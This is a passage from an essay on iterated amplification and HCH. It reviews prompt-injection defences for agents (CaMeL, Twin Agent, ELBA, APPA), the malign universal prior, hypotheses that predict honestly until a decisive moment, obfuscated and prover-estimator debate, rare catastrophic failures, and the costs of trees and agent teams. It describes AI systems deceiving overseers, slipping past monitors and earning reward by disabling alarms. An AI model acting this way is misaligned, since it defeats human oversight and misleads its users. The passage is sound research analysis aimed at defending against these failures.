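The loss is also a problem for ascription universality, which requires a tree to know whatever a simple enough program knows. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano admits that restricting a person's inputs removes the knowledge they can use only when they see something large. The restricted tree therefore can't be universal from that person's own point of view. It could instead be judged from the point of view of someone with equally restricted knowledge, but then one has to decide whether that point of view is good enough. Christiano thought this was probably all right but "definitely subtle".

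Relearning facts from outside also brings back the original danger, because a tree that has forgotten French has to trust a dictionary or translator from outside the tree. Christiano acknowledged that using outside facts means weighing their benefits against their risks. He claimed only that his approach might separate this problem from that of training the system.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

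Christiano's ideas about security attracted little further work. Someone who later searched a forum where researchers discuss such ideas found one passing reference to them in three years. Meanwhile, developers of AI agents that read email and web pages faced the same problem, and some of their defences closely resemble low-bandwidth oversight.

The simplest defences train a model to resist injected instructions or filter out suspicious text. These help, but determined attackers adapt to them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work in which attackers who adjusted their methods got past twelve recent defences. OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, consistently got around the defences of its GPT-5.5 model.

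Other designs keep outside text away from the part of the system that makes decisions. In CaMeL (2025), one model writes a complete plan from the user's request before reading anything else. A second model reads the outside text and supplies values that the plan asks for, such as a date or an address, but it can't add steps. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a more flexible design in which the model that reads can keep informing the model that acts, but only with restricted types of data, such as true-or-false values, and never with free text.

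In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) let a little free text pass between two agents. An Explore Agent reads everything but can't act, and a Safe Agent acts without seeing the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters about what to do next. They tested this on AgentDojo, a set of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks in which the tools return material containing malicious instructions, and on a version of the SWE-bench programming test with such instructions in the bug reports.

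| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 | Complete separation | 0% | 0% |
| SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

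Complete separation stopped every attack, but the agent that was supposed to fix the bug never learned what the bug was. (CaMeL's score would have been about 35% if the researchers had allowed it as many attempts as its developers did.)

Hints of 100 and 200 characters are about 17 and 33 words long, both in the range where Christiano didn't know whether attacks would appear. Hu and colleagues looked for attacks by giving attackers knowledge of the design and complete control of the Explore Agent. With a limit of 100 characters, no single hint made the Safe Agent do something harmful on its next step. Over whole tasks, with many hints, 11 of 232 attacks (4.7%) succeeded. When the researchers reran those 11 tasks five times each, none succeeded again. The failures therefore look mostly random, and voting among several runs might remove most of them. Raising the limit made the agent more useful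 but easier to attack.

Hu and colleagues offer no guarantee that stronger attacks would fail. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system that relies on firmer rules. In ELBA, a model writes programs in a language that can enforce rules about where data may go. On 21 messaging tasks from AgentDojo, with four newer models, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks with its rules on and 14 to 18 with them off. CaMeL completed 4 to 6 with its rules on and 13 to 17 with them off.

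Models have improved enough that all four resisted every standard attack even with the rules off, so those attacks are no longer a very informative test. The researchers therefore simulated a model that obeys any malicious instruction it reads. Without rules, between 16% and 42% of attacks on ELBA succeeded, depending on the model. With rules, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, but the agents completed only 40% to 48% of their tasks, compared with 67% to 76% without rules.

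*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks even more like HCH. The main agent creates a disposable branch to read untrusted text. The branch returns one of a fixed set of permitted values and disappears. The system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 trials. That result is compatible with a true attack success rate of about one in 440. If leaves failed that often, about 23 would fail in a tree with 10,000 leaves.

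### False answers that obey the rules

Isolation is much better at preventing an agent from taking forbidden actions than at preventing it from forming false beliefs. Forbidden actions may be most of the danger for an assistant that handles email. But a tree that is asked about a drug only gives an answer, so all of the harm comes from that answer being false.

Researchers who design these defences concede the point. In Dongol's mathematical model, an attack on a quarantined reader can't add an action to the plan, but it can still corrupt the reader's answer. Kravchenko and colleagues note that a malicious branch can choose a false value from the permitted set. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Its planning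 model wrote a plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. An attacker still couldn't add steps to the plan, but could deceive the model that looked at the screen and so send the agent down the wrong branch. Checking what that model saw against the page's code, or against a second model, had weaknesses too.

Even so, turning a manipulative page into a false number helps, because the parent can compare the number with others, limit its effect on a total, or ask for its source. If a leaf reads a hostile page about the drug but can return only a count of cures, it cannot persuade its parent of anything else. The manipulative text then does no more harm than an honest error of the same size, unless the attacker can reach many leaves at once.

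Rules about sources can also help. Zhou and colleagues had agents compile bibliographies on 100 topics in computer science. An ordinary agent with web search got details wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. ELBA, which could save only entries that came directly from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, made no such errors in 925. But the rule guarantees only where an entry came from, so a mistake in DBLP would also appear in the bibliography.

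The trust problem looks manageable for a fact that fits into a short answer and that several people have recorded separately. The tree can isolate each reader, restrict what it may return, and trace sources back far enough to count three pages based on one press release as a single source. To keep the chance of failure from shared errors to 3% over 10,000 questions, the tree would need three separate sources that are all wrong together no more than about three times in a million. The open web surely doesn't meet that standard for most questions, so the tree may need to make its own measurement when an answer is important.

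These methods protect much less against a source that selects what to show. If every leaf uses the search engine that shows only the ten best hospitals, the isolated readers will report those results accurately and the votes will agree. Dongol's proofs exclude tools whose replies depend on the query, such as a search engine run by an attacker, because the attacker could see each question before choosing what to show. The tree would need another way to find hospitals, such as a register of everyone who had tried the drug.

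Tampered training data is an even harder problem, because it may have shaped every copy before anyone asks a question. None of these tests covers it. A tree could compare the data with a separately collected sample, as long as that sample is large enough to reveal the change. With 400 false records among 10,000, the recorded cure rate would fall from 59% to 55%, and a fresh sample of 100 patients could easily miss a difference that small.

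The dog labellers face a harder choice because a photograph, unlike its label, is too large to view safely. Somebody has to look at the whole picture, or the tree has to trust a network that did. A quarantined copy could look at the picture and return only the name of a breed, which would protect the rest of the tree from anything hidden in the picture, but the parent would still have to trust that the copy had named the right breed.

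## Whether a hypothesis can be trusted because it fits the data

Suppose every record that reaches the tree is true, nobody has selected or altered the records, and each copy reports honestly. The tree still has to search for hypotheses that explain the records, and a wide enough search can return one that fits them perfectly but is dangerous to rely on.

The danger is easiest to see when people judge the results. Suppose copies judge many random proposals, as Christiano had suggested. If one proposal in a trillion is a real solution and one in a billion is nonsense that convinces the judges, convincing nonsense will outnumber real solutions by 1,000 to one. Christiano recognised that such a search might turn up an attack on the evaluators, but pointed out that the tree could spend far more effort on evaluation than on the search. The approach therefore depends on whether amplification can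 build a secure enough evaluator.

A good fit to past data shows only that a hypothesis has predicted well so far. Checking the fit looks safer because no clever argument can change what happened to 10,000 patients, but the hypothesis may fit either because it's true or because it contains a process with aims of its own, which gains by predicting well until an important question comes up. A hypothesis that fits for the second reason is called malign.

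### Programs with somebody inside

Christiano first made this argument in 2016 about the universal prior, an idealized method of prediction also called the Solomonoff prior. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, set it out in more detail. The method uses every computer program that would print the data seen so far. The probability of a string x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over every program p that prints x, with lengths in bits. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another therefore counts 1,024 times as much. Running time makes no difference, and no real computer could carry out the calculation.

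Suppose someone uses this method to predict what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person and the room around them. Another might simulate the universe from its beginning and pick out that person's keyboard. The second program would take far longer to run, but its code could be shorter, because the starting state of a universe may be simpler to describe than the state of a room.

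A third program might simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and broadcast what the person types. This is roundabout, but the shortest programs often are. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which every letter outside quotation marks has to appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost anything in it would be to spell out one command, which runs quoted text as ordinary Python, and put the real program in quotation marks. Nearly every short program would therefore bypass any safety features of the new language.

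Xu argues that a universe with intelligent life may need only a very short program. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to a fixed rule. Xu estimates that the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction about which cell to read would take about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The observations that someone would use before an important decision contain at least a million bytes, so any program that fits them is more than long enough to include a program for such a universe.

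The inhabitants might work out that their universe is a short program, and that someone elsewhere could be using such programs to make decisions. They could take control of whatever part of their universe the program is likely to output, and use it to send accurate predictions so that their program keeps its weight. When a decision they cared about came up, they would send a false prediction.

They also have an advantage over the straightforward program, which has to pick out one keyboard from everything in the universe. They can concentrate on places where someone is making an important decision using a version of the prior that favours their own universe. Xu guesses that they could ignore all but one universe in a million to a billion, and all but one decision in a thousand. Together these improve their odds by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, equivalent to making their program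 30 to 40 bits shorter.

### How much of this to believe

One objection is that a program whose predictions are honest at first and deceptive later must be longer than one that stays honest, because it has to specify the deception. Xu answers that the program only has to describe a universe, and the inhabitants of that universe decide to lie. Another objection is that the inhabitants of rival universes might want different things and cancel each other out. Xu replies that those in the simplest universe could dominate, or that each of 100 rival groups could act 1% of the time.

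The discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* is about whether the inhabitants could control the output at all, since they can't see what their program prints. In one example, 80 instructions could each print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. That gives 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁸, and nothing the inhabitants observe favours any of them. Christiano replied that very few output rules read a particular camera on Earth either. The inhabitants could send their message in many ways at once, such as with star-sized clumps of matter or a quadrillion cameras. Their message would only need to be easier to read than one camera built without the program in mind.

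The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). No program can compute the universal prior, so the inhabitants of a program cannot simulate the people who use it. They could study people who use a practical substitute, but the substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow. One commenter replied that an expert on a panel can guess how a government weighs advice without simulating the government. The commenter conceded that a malign hypothesis has to predict more efficiently than the algorithm searching for it, but added that real algorithms are rarely as efficient as possible.

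In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) took the argument more seriously than before. The universal prior treats observations from inside a star much like observations from a robot's camera, so a straightforward program needs extra bits to specify the camera. Simulators who care only about decision makers get most of that specification without extra bits. But Wyeth listed what their universe would need, including simple laws, life that evolves fairly early, enormous computing power and inhabitants with a strong interest in influencing other universes. Wyeth guessed that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

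That seems a reasonable guess about simulated civilizations, but the worry may not depend on them. Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the reasoning doesn't need the universal prior. A reviewer of Xu's post thought any powerful AI system could be vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, treats hypotheses as directly about its own observations, and is capable enough to consider who might be simulating it. Another commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any such argument.

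A tree looking for the best predictor among billions of neural networks is also searching a space of programs. If one of those networks had a goal, and predicting well would keep it in use, it would predict well and the search would favour it as it would an honest network. Xu notes that Christiano makes roughly this argument about neural networks and offers learning the prior as a possible remedy. A commenter on Christiano's post about that proposal asked how a search that might be malign could be trusted to find a safe background text. Anything able to manipulate the search would have a reason to choose a text that looked safe but contained a trap.

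### Searching a hypothesis for a plot

In his 2018 replies to critics, Christiano argued that a malign hypothesis must include reasoning about how to subvert the system, presumably including when a false prediction would help it do so and how to avoid detection until then. If the tree can decompose that reasoning into pieces that copies understand, they can inspect the hypothesis before anyone relies on it and reject it if they find such reasoning.

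This might seem circular, because the copies may have to search for explanations of what they find, and those explanations could be malign too. Christiano thought the later searches would be easier than the first, because the copies would need only the kinds of search that the hypothesis itself uses to make sense of the world. Each check could then rely on simpler checks, down to ones that a single person can do.

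The defence does not require the tree to understand a hypothesis fully. People can use a network that recognises huskies in a way nobody can explain, provided that no part of it is working against them.

The argument assumes that the tree can follow any reasoning good enough to deceive it. A hypothesis that deliberately deceives people must, almost by definition, reason about them, but that reasoning may not break down into steps people can follow. A tree with ascription universality would satisfy the assumption, because it would know at least as much as the hypothesis does. If some style of reasoning works well but the tree can't follow it, a malign hypothesis could use it to plan its deception.

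### Arithmetic with no visible motive

Christiano's stock-market program, which reads its forecast from one corner of a grid of numbers, is a good test of this premise. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he doubts that the tree could rely on an argument for why the program works. Finding the argument might be much harder than finding the program, and a version people could understand might be much longer.

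Copies that inspect the program one step at a time could miss a plot, because each step only does something simple, such as comparing or multiplying two numbers. In a program that runs the Game of Life, for example, each step counts a cell's live neighbours and turns the cell on or off, so the copies could check a billion steps without discovering that the grid contained a civilization. Any plotting would be in patterns across enormous numbers of cells, just as Alice, in Christiano's atom-by-atom simulation of a room, appears only as a pattern of atoms.

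The copies need a bridging hypothesis to find the plot. They could test a hypothesis about Alice against records of her movements, but there are no records of a plan that nobody has carried out. The malign program has also behaved like an honest one on every past question, so its past behavior doesn't reveal the plot either.

Christiano hopes that a careful reasoner would prefer an explanation that accounts for two things at once. If a program contained agents who want to predict well, that would explain both the strange patterns in it and its success. The tree might therefore come to believe in the agents before they had done any harm. But someone has to think of that explanation first, and finding an explanation may be much harder than finding the program.

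So the defence is plausible for a hypothesis written as a short text, which copies can read and question, but much weaker for one that works through billions of steps that look meaningless.

### A flaw that nobody can find

A long argument can hide a mistake even when people can follow each step. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

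Testing whether a number is prime shows how someone can know that an error exists without knowing where it is. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 must have smaller factors, though the calculation doesn't show what they are. Now suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 617-digit number is prime because it has no factors below some point and none above it. An honest opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but can't tell which half of the argument is wrong without finding a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for numbers so large. The debater can keep dividing the range, and the claim that a piece contains no factor will be true of almost every piece a judge examines.

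Barnes and Christiano give a method that doesn't need special numbers. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". One of these must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each the same way, using new uncertain statements. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 claims, and exactly one is false. A judge who checked 1,000 of them at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

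Such arguments can be hard to tell from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of each of two honest arguments and already had around 30 claims in each. The largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between about 100% and 96%, so a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. An experienced physicist might sense that the dishonest approach was messier but have no way to prove it to the judge.

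Researchers concluded that people can trust a long argument only if it's small enough for them to find a flaw by checking, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many flaws. This also applies to amplification. A person in the tree may split a question into parts that the model can't answer, and the resulting tree can look just like a good one unless someone unpacks all of it. Formal mathematics largely avoids the problem because a proof checker can go through every step. But when each step needs human judgement, checking everything may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation an AI system can follow quickly may be far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge.

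A library-sized background text is especially vulnerable to this problem. Shah's method of repeatedly halving the text until two debaters disagree about one sentence works only if the debaters know which half to examine. A debater might know that the text leads to false forecasts without knowing which of its trillion words is responsible. Christiano moved away from such large texts partly because of considerations like these.

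### Estimates in place of objections

In the debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, the honest side had to point to a flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement. The prover, Alice, answers a question and splits her answer into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how probable each combination of true and false subclaims is. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They split that subclaim in the same way, and repeat the process until they reach one that a person can judge.

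Alice gains points if the next estimate, or the person's final judgement, differs from Bob's figure in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction. Bob's score is the opposite of hers. She also starts with a small reward that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, all of them necessary, and one is false, but neither player can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false, so the conclusion fails, and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, her average gain when a person judges it is

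0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0

Alice therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw from herself as well as from Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average gain from wrong answers small. Bob's strategy needs only moderately more computation than Alice's if each claim has few subclaims. But the computation includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, from 64 for two to about a billion for ten.

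An honest Alice faces a different problem, because Bob can express doubt about everything. She is sure to win only if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of changing, for some number ρ. For example, if two-thirds of studies favour a drug, at least a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, the worst possible value for ten subclaims.

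Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in how the first version of the proof defined stability. In the corrected version of July 2026, a low ρ matters a great deal. With ρ = 4, ten levels of subclaims and a target of more than 95% correct answers, the theorem requires Alice's arguments to be answerable and stable on all but about one question in 420 million. Training might succeed under weaker conditions, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

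This is progress on safety, because a dishonest Alice can no longer win just by making her argument impenetrable. But the method also rejects some true answers, because the only arguments for them are delicate. Researchers who discussed the result online disagreed about its importance. One thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of methods that break problems into parts. Another replied that obfuscation now threatens mainly the honest side's ability to win, unless Bob's strategy takes too much computation in practice.

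An argument that a large hypothesis contains a plot can rest on one passage that people can examine, so doubts about the other passages hardly matter. Arguing that it contains no plot is much less stable, because the argument fails if even one passage is harmful, and no form of argument is less stable than that. The method therefore seems better suited to confirming a plot that somebody has found than to certifying that there isn't one.

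### Failures too rare to show up in training

The guarantees that Alice can't profit from wrong answers and that she will usually be right hold only on average over many questions. Kokotajlo's objection to learning the prior shows that an average can be good even when a rare answer is catastrophic. Suppose a model trains on N answers from people, then answers 10N more questions drawn from the same pool, with no way to distinguish them from training questions. On each question, it has a 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer. It then has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards.

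The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that a finite amount of training could leave such a model undetected, even though training on the right kinds of question helps a lot. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, people would need to check about 30N answers, three times as many as the model will ever give in use. Christiano hoped to deal with rare failures through some generalization of adversarial training, in which people look for situations that make a model fail. He also acknowledged that real questions change after training, so they won't all come from the same pool as the training questions.

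The same gap appears in the dispute over malign priors. A commenter under Wyeth's post defended a computable version of the universal prior by citing a limit on its total error. If an accurate and fast enough program takes K bits to describe, the method's total loss will exceed that program's by at most about K bits, however many predictions it makes. But with K = 1,000, the limit allows the method to give the truth a probability of only one in a million 50 times. Another commenter objected that a hypothesis with goals could wait as long as it liked to make its false prediction when it mattered.

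Voting among three copies would handle the random failures in Kokotajlo's model fairly well, because two copies would almost never fail on the same question. It wouldn't help if the same signal triggered all three to fail.

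## What the tree costs compared with training directly on the data

Most of the defences against false sources and malign hypotheses add work. Three leaves answer a question that one could have answered, and copies search a hypothesis for scheming before anyone relies on it. A developer who trains a network directly on the data does none of this extra work. If that network also predicts better, many people will use it despite the dangers. The case for the tree's safety therefore depends partly on its competitiveness, meaning whether it is roughly as capable as the alternative and costs about as much.

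### Keeping up with a system that learns from everything

In the comments under *Learning the prior*, Christiano wanted a safe system to be as good as an unaligned one, meaning one trained without the safety method. He didn't think doing better than people was enough. The unaligned system learns from the whole dataset D, so the safe system has to learn from D too.

Elsewhere, he gave an example of what can go wrong otherwise, in which someone wants an AI system to protect them from attack. After training on past attacks, the system may have learned a defence that works for reasons its user can't follow. If the user rewards only steps whose benefits they can foresee, the system has no incentive to use it, and a rival system trained on results will do better. Rewarding the system whenever the user sees no sign of an attack would provide that incentive, but the system could also earn the reward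 by disabling the alarms.

Christiano thought competitiveness also mattered inside the tree, to keep HCH stable against its own internal pressure to optimize. Presumably he meant that copies looking for the best answer can run searches or train networks. If these work better than the careful way of reading the data, the copies will be tempted to rely on them, and the tree will then depend on the kind of computation it was meant to replace.

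The tree could sometimes learn more than direct training would from the same records. Christiano thinks neural networks need more data than they should because they start from strange assumptions, so a system that starts from people's assumptions might need less. This would help most with a rare disease that has a few hundred records, and least with a subject that has billions.

### A billion readers for one question

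Suppose D contains ten trillion words and each reader can take in 10,000. A literal tree then needs

10¹³ ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁹

leaves, or a billion readers. If each one reads for an hour, and a working year has 2,000 hours, they need 500,000 working years. Combining their reports adds fairly little. With ten reports to each parent, the levels above the leaves hold about 111 million people, or 11% more.

All this work answers one question, and the readers may have to start again for the next. Questions about connections between passages can take far more work. A billion leaves form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and spending an hour on each pair would take 250 trillion working years. In the household example, sorting the records by address would avoid nearly all of that work, but someone would first have to think of looking at households.

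Language models read much more cheaply than people. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives a price of $8 per million tokens of new input for Claude Fable 5.2. The ten trillion words in D are about 13 trillion tokens, so one pass would cost a little over $100 million, plus the cost of the model's output. A billion hours of human reading at $20 an hour would cost $20 billion.

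Training directly on D still takes less computation if people have more than a few questions. By a common rule of thumb, training a network on a token takes about three times as much computation as having it read the token. A tree of models that rereads all of D for each question would, by the fourth question, have used more computation than training one network of the same size on D. The trained network could then answer further questions without reading D again.

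### Why nobody runs the whole tree

Supporters of iterated amplification aren't troubled by these figures, because training never runs the full tree and instead samples one place in it at a time. A reasoner at that place might split a question into ten parts, and the current model answers each part in place of the whole branch below it. This takes one reasoner and ten model answers, whether those branches would have held ten people or a billion.

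Christiano therefore thought that even a very wasteful tree would hardly slow down training. A copy can rerun an entire branch without extra computation if a model stands in for that branch. A wasteful design might need more rounds of training, but he expected the pace to depend mostly on how quickly the underlying network could learn.

The toy tasks in the 2018 experiments needed at most 24,000 calls to the program that broke up questions. If a realistic task needed a thousand times as many, and a person spent an hour on each, the work would take 12,000 working years, about 2.4% of the time needed for the literal tree. People wouldn't have to do most of this work, because a second model can learn to imitate their steps.

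Christiano made a similar argument about the overseer, the person or system that judges a model's actions. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the model and judges a fraction p of its actions, the total cost is 1 + 10p times the cost of running the model alone. Judging every action makes training eleven times as expensive, but judging one in a hundred adds only 10%. Judging fewer actions helps only if the model can learn nearly as well from occasional judgements as from constant ones.

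The whole reply depends on distillation. The model has to learn from a few million sampled places in the tree how the rest of the tree would answer. This seems plausible for a method such as adding up cures, which works the same way everywhere, but much less plausible for facts. Even if all 24 million visits went to different leaves, people would read only 2.4% of D, and a fact that appears only in the other 97.6% would never reach the model this way.

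The model could read the relevant passages when a question comes up, but it would then have to do this reading for every question. It could instead learn the facts in advance through ordinary training on D, which is how language models acquire most of their knowledge. This is comparatively efficient, but it brings back the problem of inaccessible information. The 2018 experiments avoided this choice by giving the model all the relevant facts with each question.

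Distillation can also lose accuracy in each round. If each round makes 1% of the correct answers wrong, about 90% are still correct after ten rounds, compared with about 60% if each round makes 5% wrong.

A commenter also questioned how well the finished model would perform. A network trained on a simple score may learn to represent that score accurately and search for actions that do well on it. A network of the same size trained to satisfy a much larger overseer has a more complicated target to predict, so it may have to predict less accurately or consider fewer actions. It could therefore perform worse than the first network, even setting aside the extra resources needed to train it.

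### Paying for the data once

Condensing D into a background text Z removes the need to read D for every question. The commenter who had asked Christiano why a tree couldn't consult D directly came to think of this as amortization, which here means doing the work once and reusing the result many times.

Suppose reading all of D costs R, finding a good Z costs as much as K readings, and answering a question with Z costs c. For n questions, consulting D directly costs nR, while condensing it first costs KR + nc. Condensing is cheaper when

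n > K / (1 − c/R)

If the search takes 1,000 readings of D and using Z takes 1% as much work as reading D, condensing makes up for the work of the search after about 1,010 questions. If using Z takes half as much work as reading D, that rises to 2,000 questions. If using Z takes as much work as reading D, condensing never makes up for the search.

If Z is about the size of a network's weights, as Christiano expected, using it could take much less work than reading D. A network with 100 billion weights has one weight for every hundred words in a ten-trillion-word dataset. A long search for Z could then be worthwhile for a system that answers millions of questions, but probably not for a city with a single question about its transit system.

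The main uncertainty is the size of K. The model that forecasts from each candidate Z may be harder to train than a network fitted directly to D, and the model and Z have to improve together. Christiano's partial answer was that the model needs to be accurate only for texts close to the current Z, which may not be much harder than ordinary training. As the commenter noted, the predictions for past questions in D are useful only for finding Z, so making them is extra work that answers no new questions.

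### When understanding costs more than running

A trained network is already a condensed version of D, so extracting knowledge from the network would avoid the search for Z. But understanding the network may take far more work than running it.

Christiano had hoped that a tree would need only a constant multiple k of a program's budget N to match the program's knowledge. A participant in the discussion under *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* disputed this and thought the required budget could grow faster than N, or even faster than any fixed power of N.

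| Steps the program takes | Cost if understanding takes 10N | Cost if understanding takes N² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 1 trillion trillion |

With a constant factor of 10, safety requires the same proportion of extra compute however capable developers' models become. If the compute grows with the square, safety requires a million times the compute of running the smaller program and a trillion times that of running the larger one. Nobody in the discussion had measurements showing which pattern is more realistic.

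The tree could also spread the work of understanding a program over many uses if the program stays the same. Even if understanding it takes a thousand times as much work as running it once, that matters little if people run it a million times. But a model keeps changing during training, so the tree would have to keep updating its understanding.

The alternative suggested in the discussion is to treat any program as suspect if the tree can't understand it within kN steps. This limits the computation spent on inspection but sacrifices performance relative to a rival, who could still use the rejected program.

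The same participant pointed out a strange consequence of requiring the overseer to understand everything the network is doing. Training changes a network's weights in small steps from a random starting point, so under this requirement it amounts to writing a program by hand through a very long series of small changes. Ordinary programming methods would probably be much more efficient. So amplification may need machine learning less than it seems to, or it may have to be safe even when the overseer doesn't understand the whole model. Christiano's plan to search a hypothesis only for harmful reasoning relies on the second possibility, and should take less work than explaining everything the model does.

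### What teams of agents cost

Token counts from teams of language models show how much computation dividing up work can take. Willison quotes Anthropic's figures from 2025, when a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. Anthropic's multi-agent research system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal test. The Decoder describes token use as a key factor in performance, so some of the gain may have come from doing more work and not from dividing it.

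These figures describe something close to an amplification step without distillation, so the user pays for the whole team with every use. If distillation worked well, users would run only the trained model, and most of the fourfold cost would come from training.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, separated the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of using more tokens by giving single agents and small teams the same tools and the same total number of tokens. They compared 260 combinations of model, task and team design, and estimated how many extra tokens each kind of team needed to match a single agent. The last column below gives the change in average score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, when the token totals were equal.

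| How the agents worked | Extra tokens needed to match one agent | Change in score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, then pooled their results | 58% | −14.9% |
| Under a lead agent | 285% | −3.1% |
| By exchanging messages with each other | 263% | −5.4% |
| Under a lead agent, while also exchanging messages | 515% | −2.1% |

The effect of teamwork depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, a team with a lead agent scored 80.8% higher than a single agent with the same budget. On a planning game in which each step depended on the previous ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. The average change across all the tests was −0.3%.

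Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is rough, since their statistical model explained only a little over a third of the variation in results. But it suggests that dividing work may become less worthwhile as individual models improve, unless the task is too large for one model.

Splitting the work can also save tokens, because an agent usually rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent that takes 100 steps reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) tokens, or about 5 million. If ten agents take ten steps each, they read only 550,000 tokens in total. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports a similar advantage in speed. A team built from a model with 8 billion weights answered in 7.9 seconds on average, compared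 with 21.8 seconds for the same model working alone and 32.9 seconds for one with 32 billion weights.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams, but the single agents and teams were answering different kinds of question, so this is weak evidence that teams use fewer tokens for the same work.

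The two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem give some idea of costs on a much larger scale. Martin reports that the first, in September 2026, took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. A later team of 1,000 agents used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. At the public prices Franzen gives for comparable models, the output would have cost about $300,000 for the first proof and $80,000 for the second, excluding input tokens.

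The second team had a newer model and some lemmas from the first proof, so we can't attribute the lower cost to its size alone. It was also about nine times as fast, which is the clearer benefit of having so many agents. But large teams need computing infrastructure as well as tokens. A single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart, so the developers gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine.

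OpenAI used an even larger team on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that has carried a $1 million prize since 2000. TechSpot (2026) reported that the team had 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that formalizing and checking the proof took another 17 hours. If every agent worked for all 88 hours, they put in 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years at the 2,000 hours per year used for the literal tree. People might pay several times the cost of a single agent for a result like this, but not for every routine question about salt.
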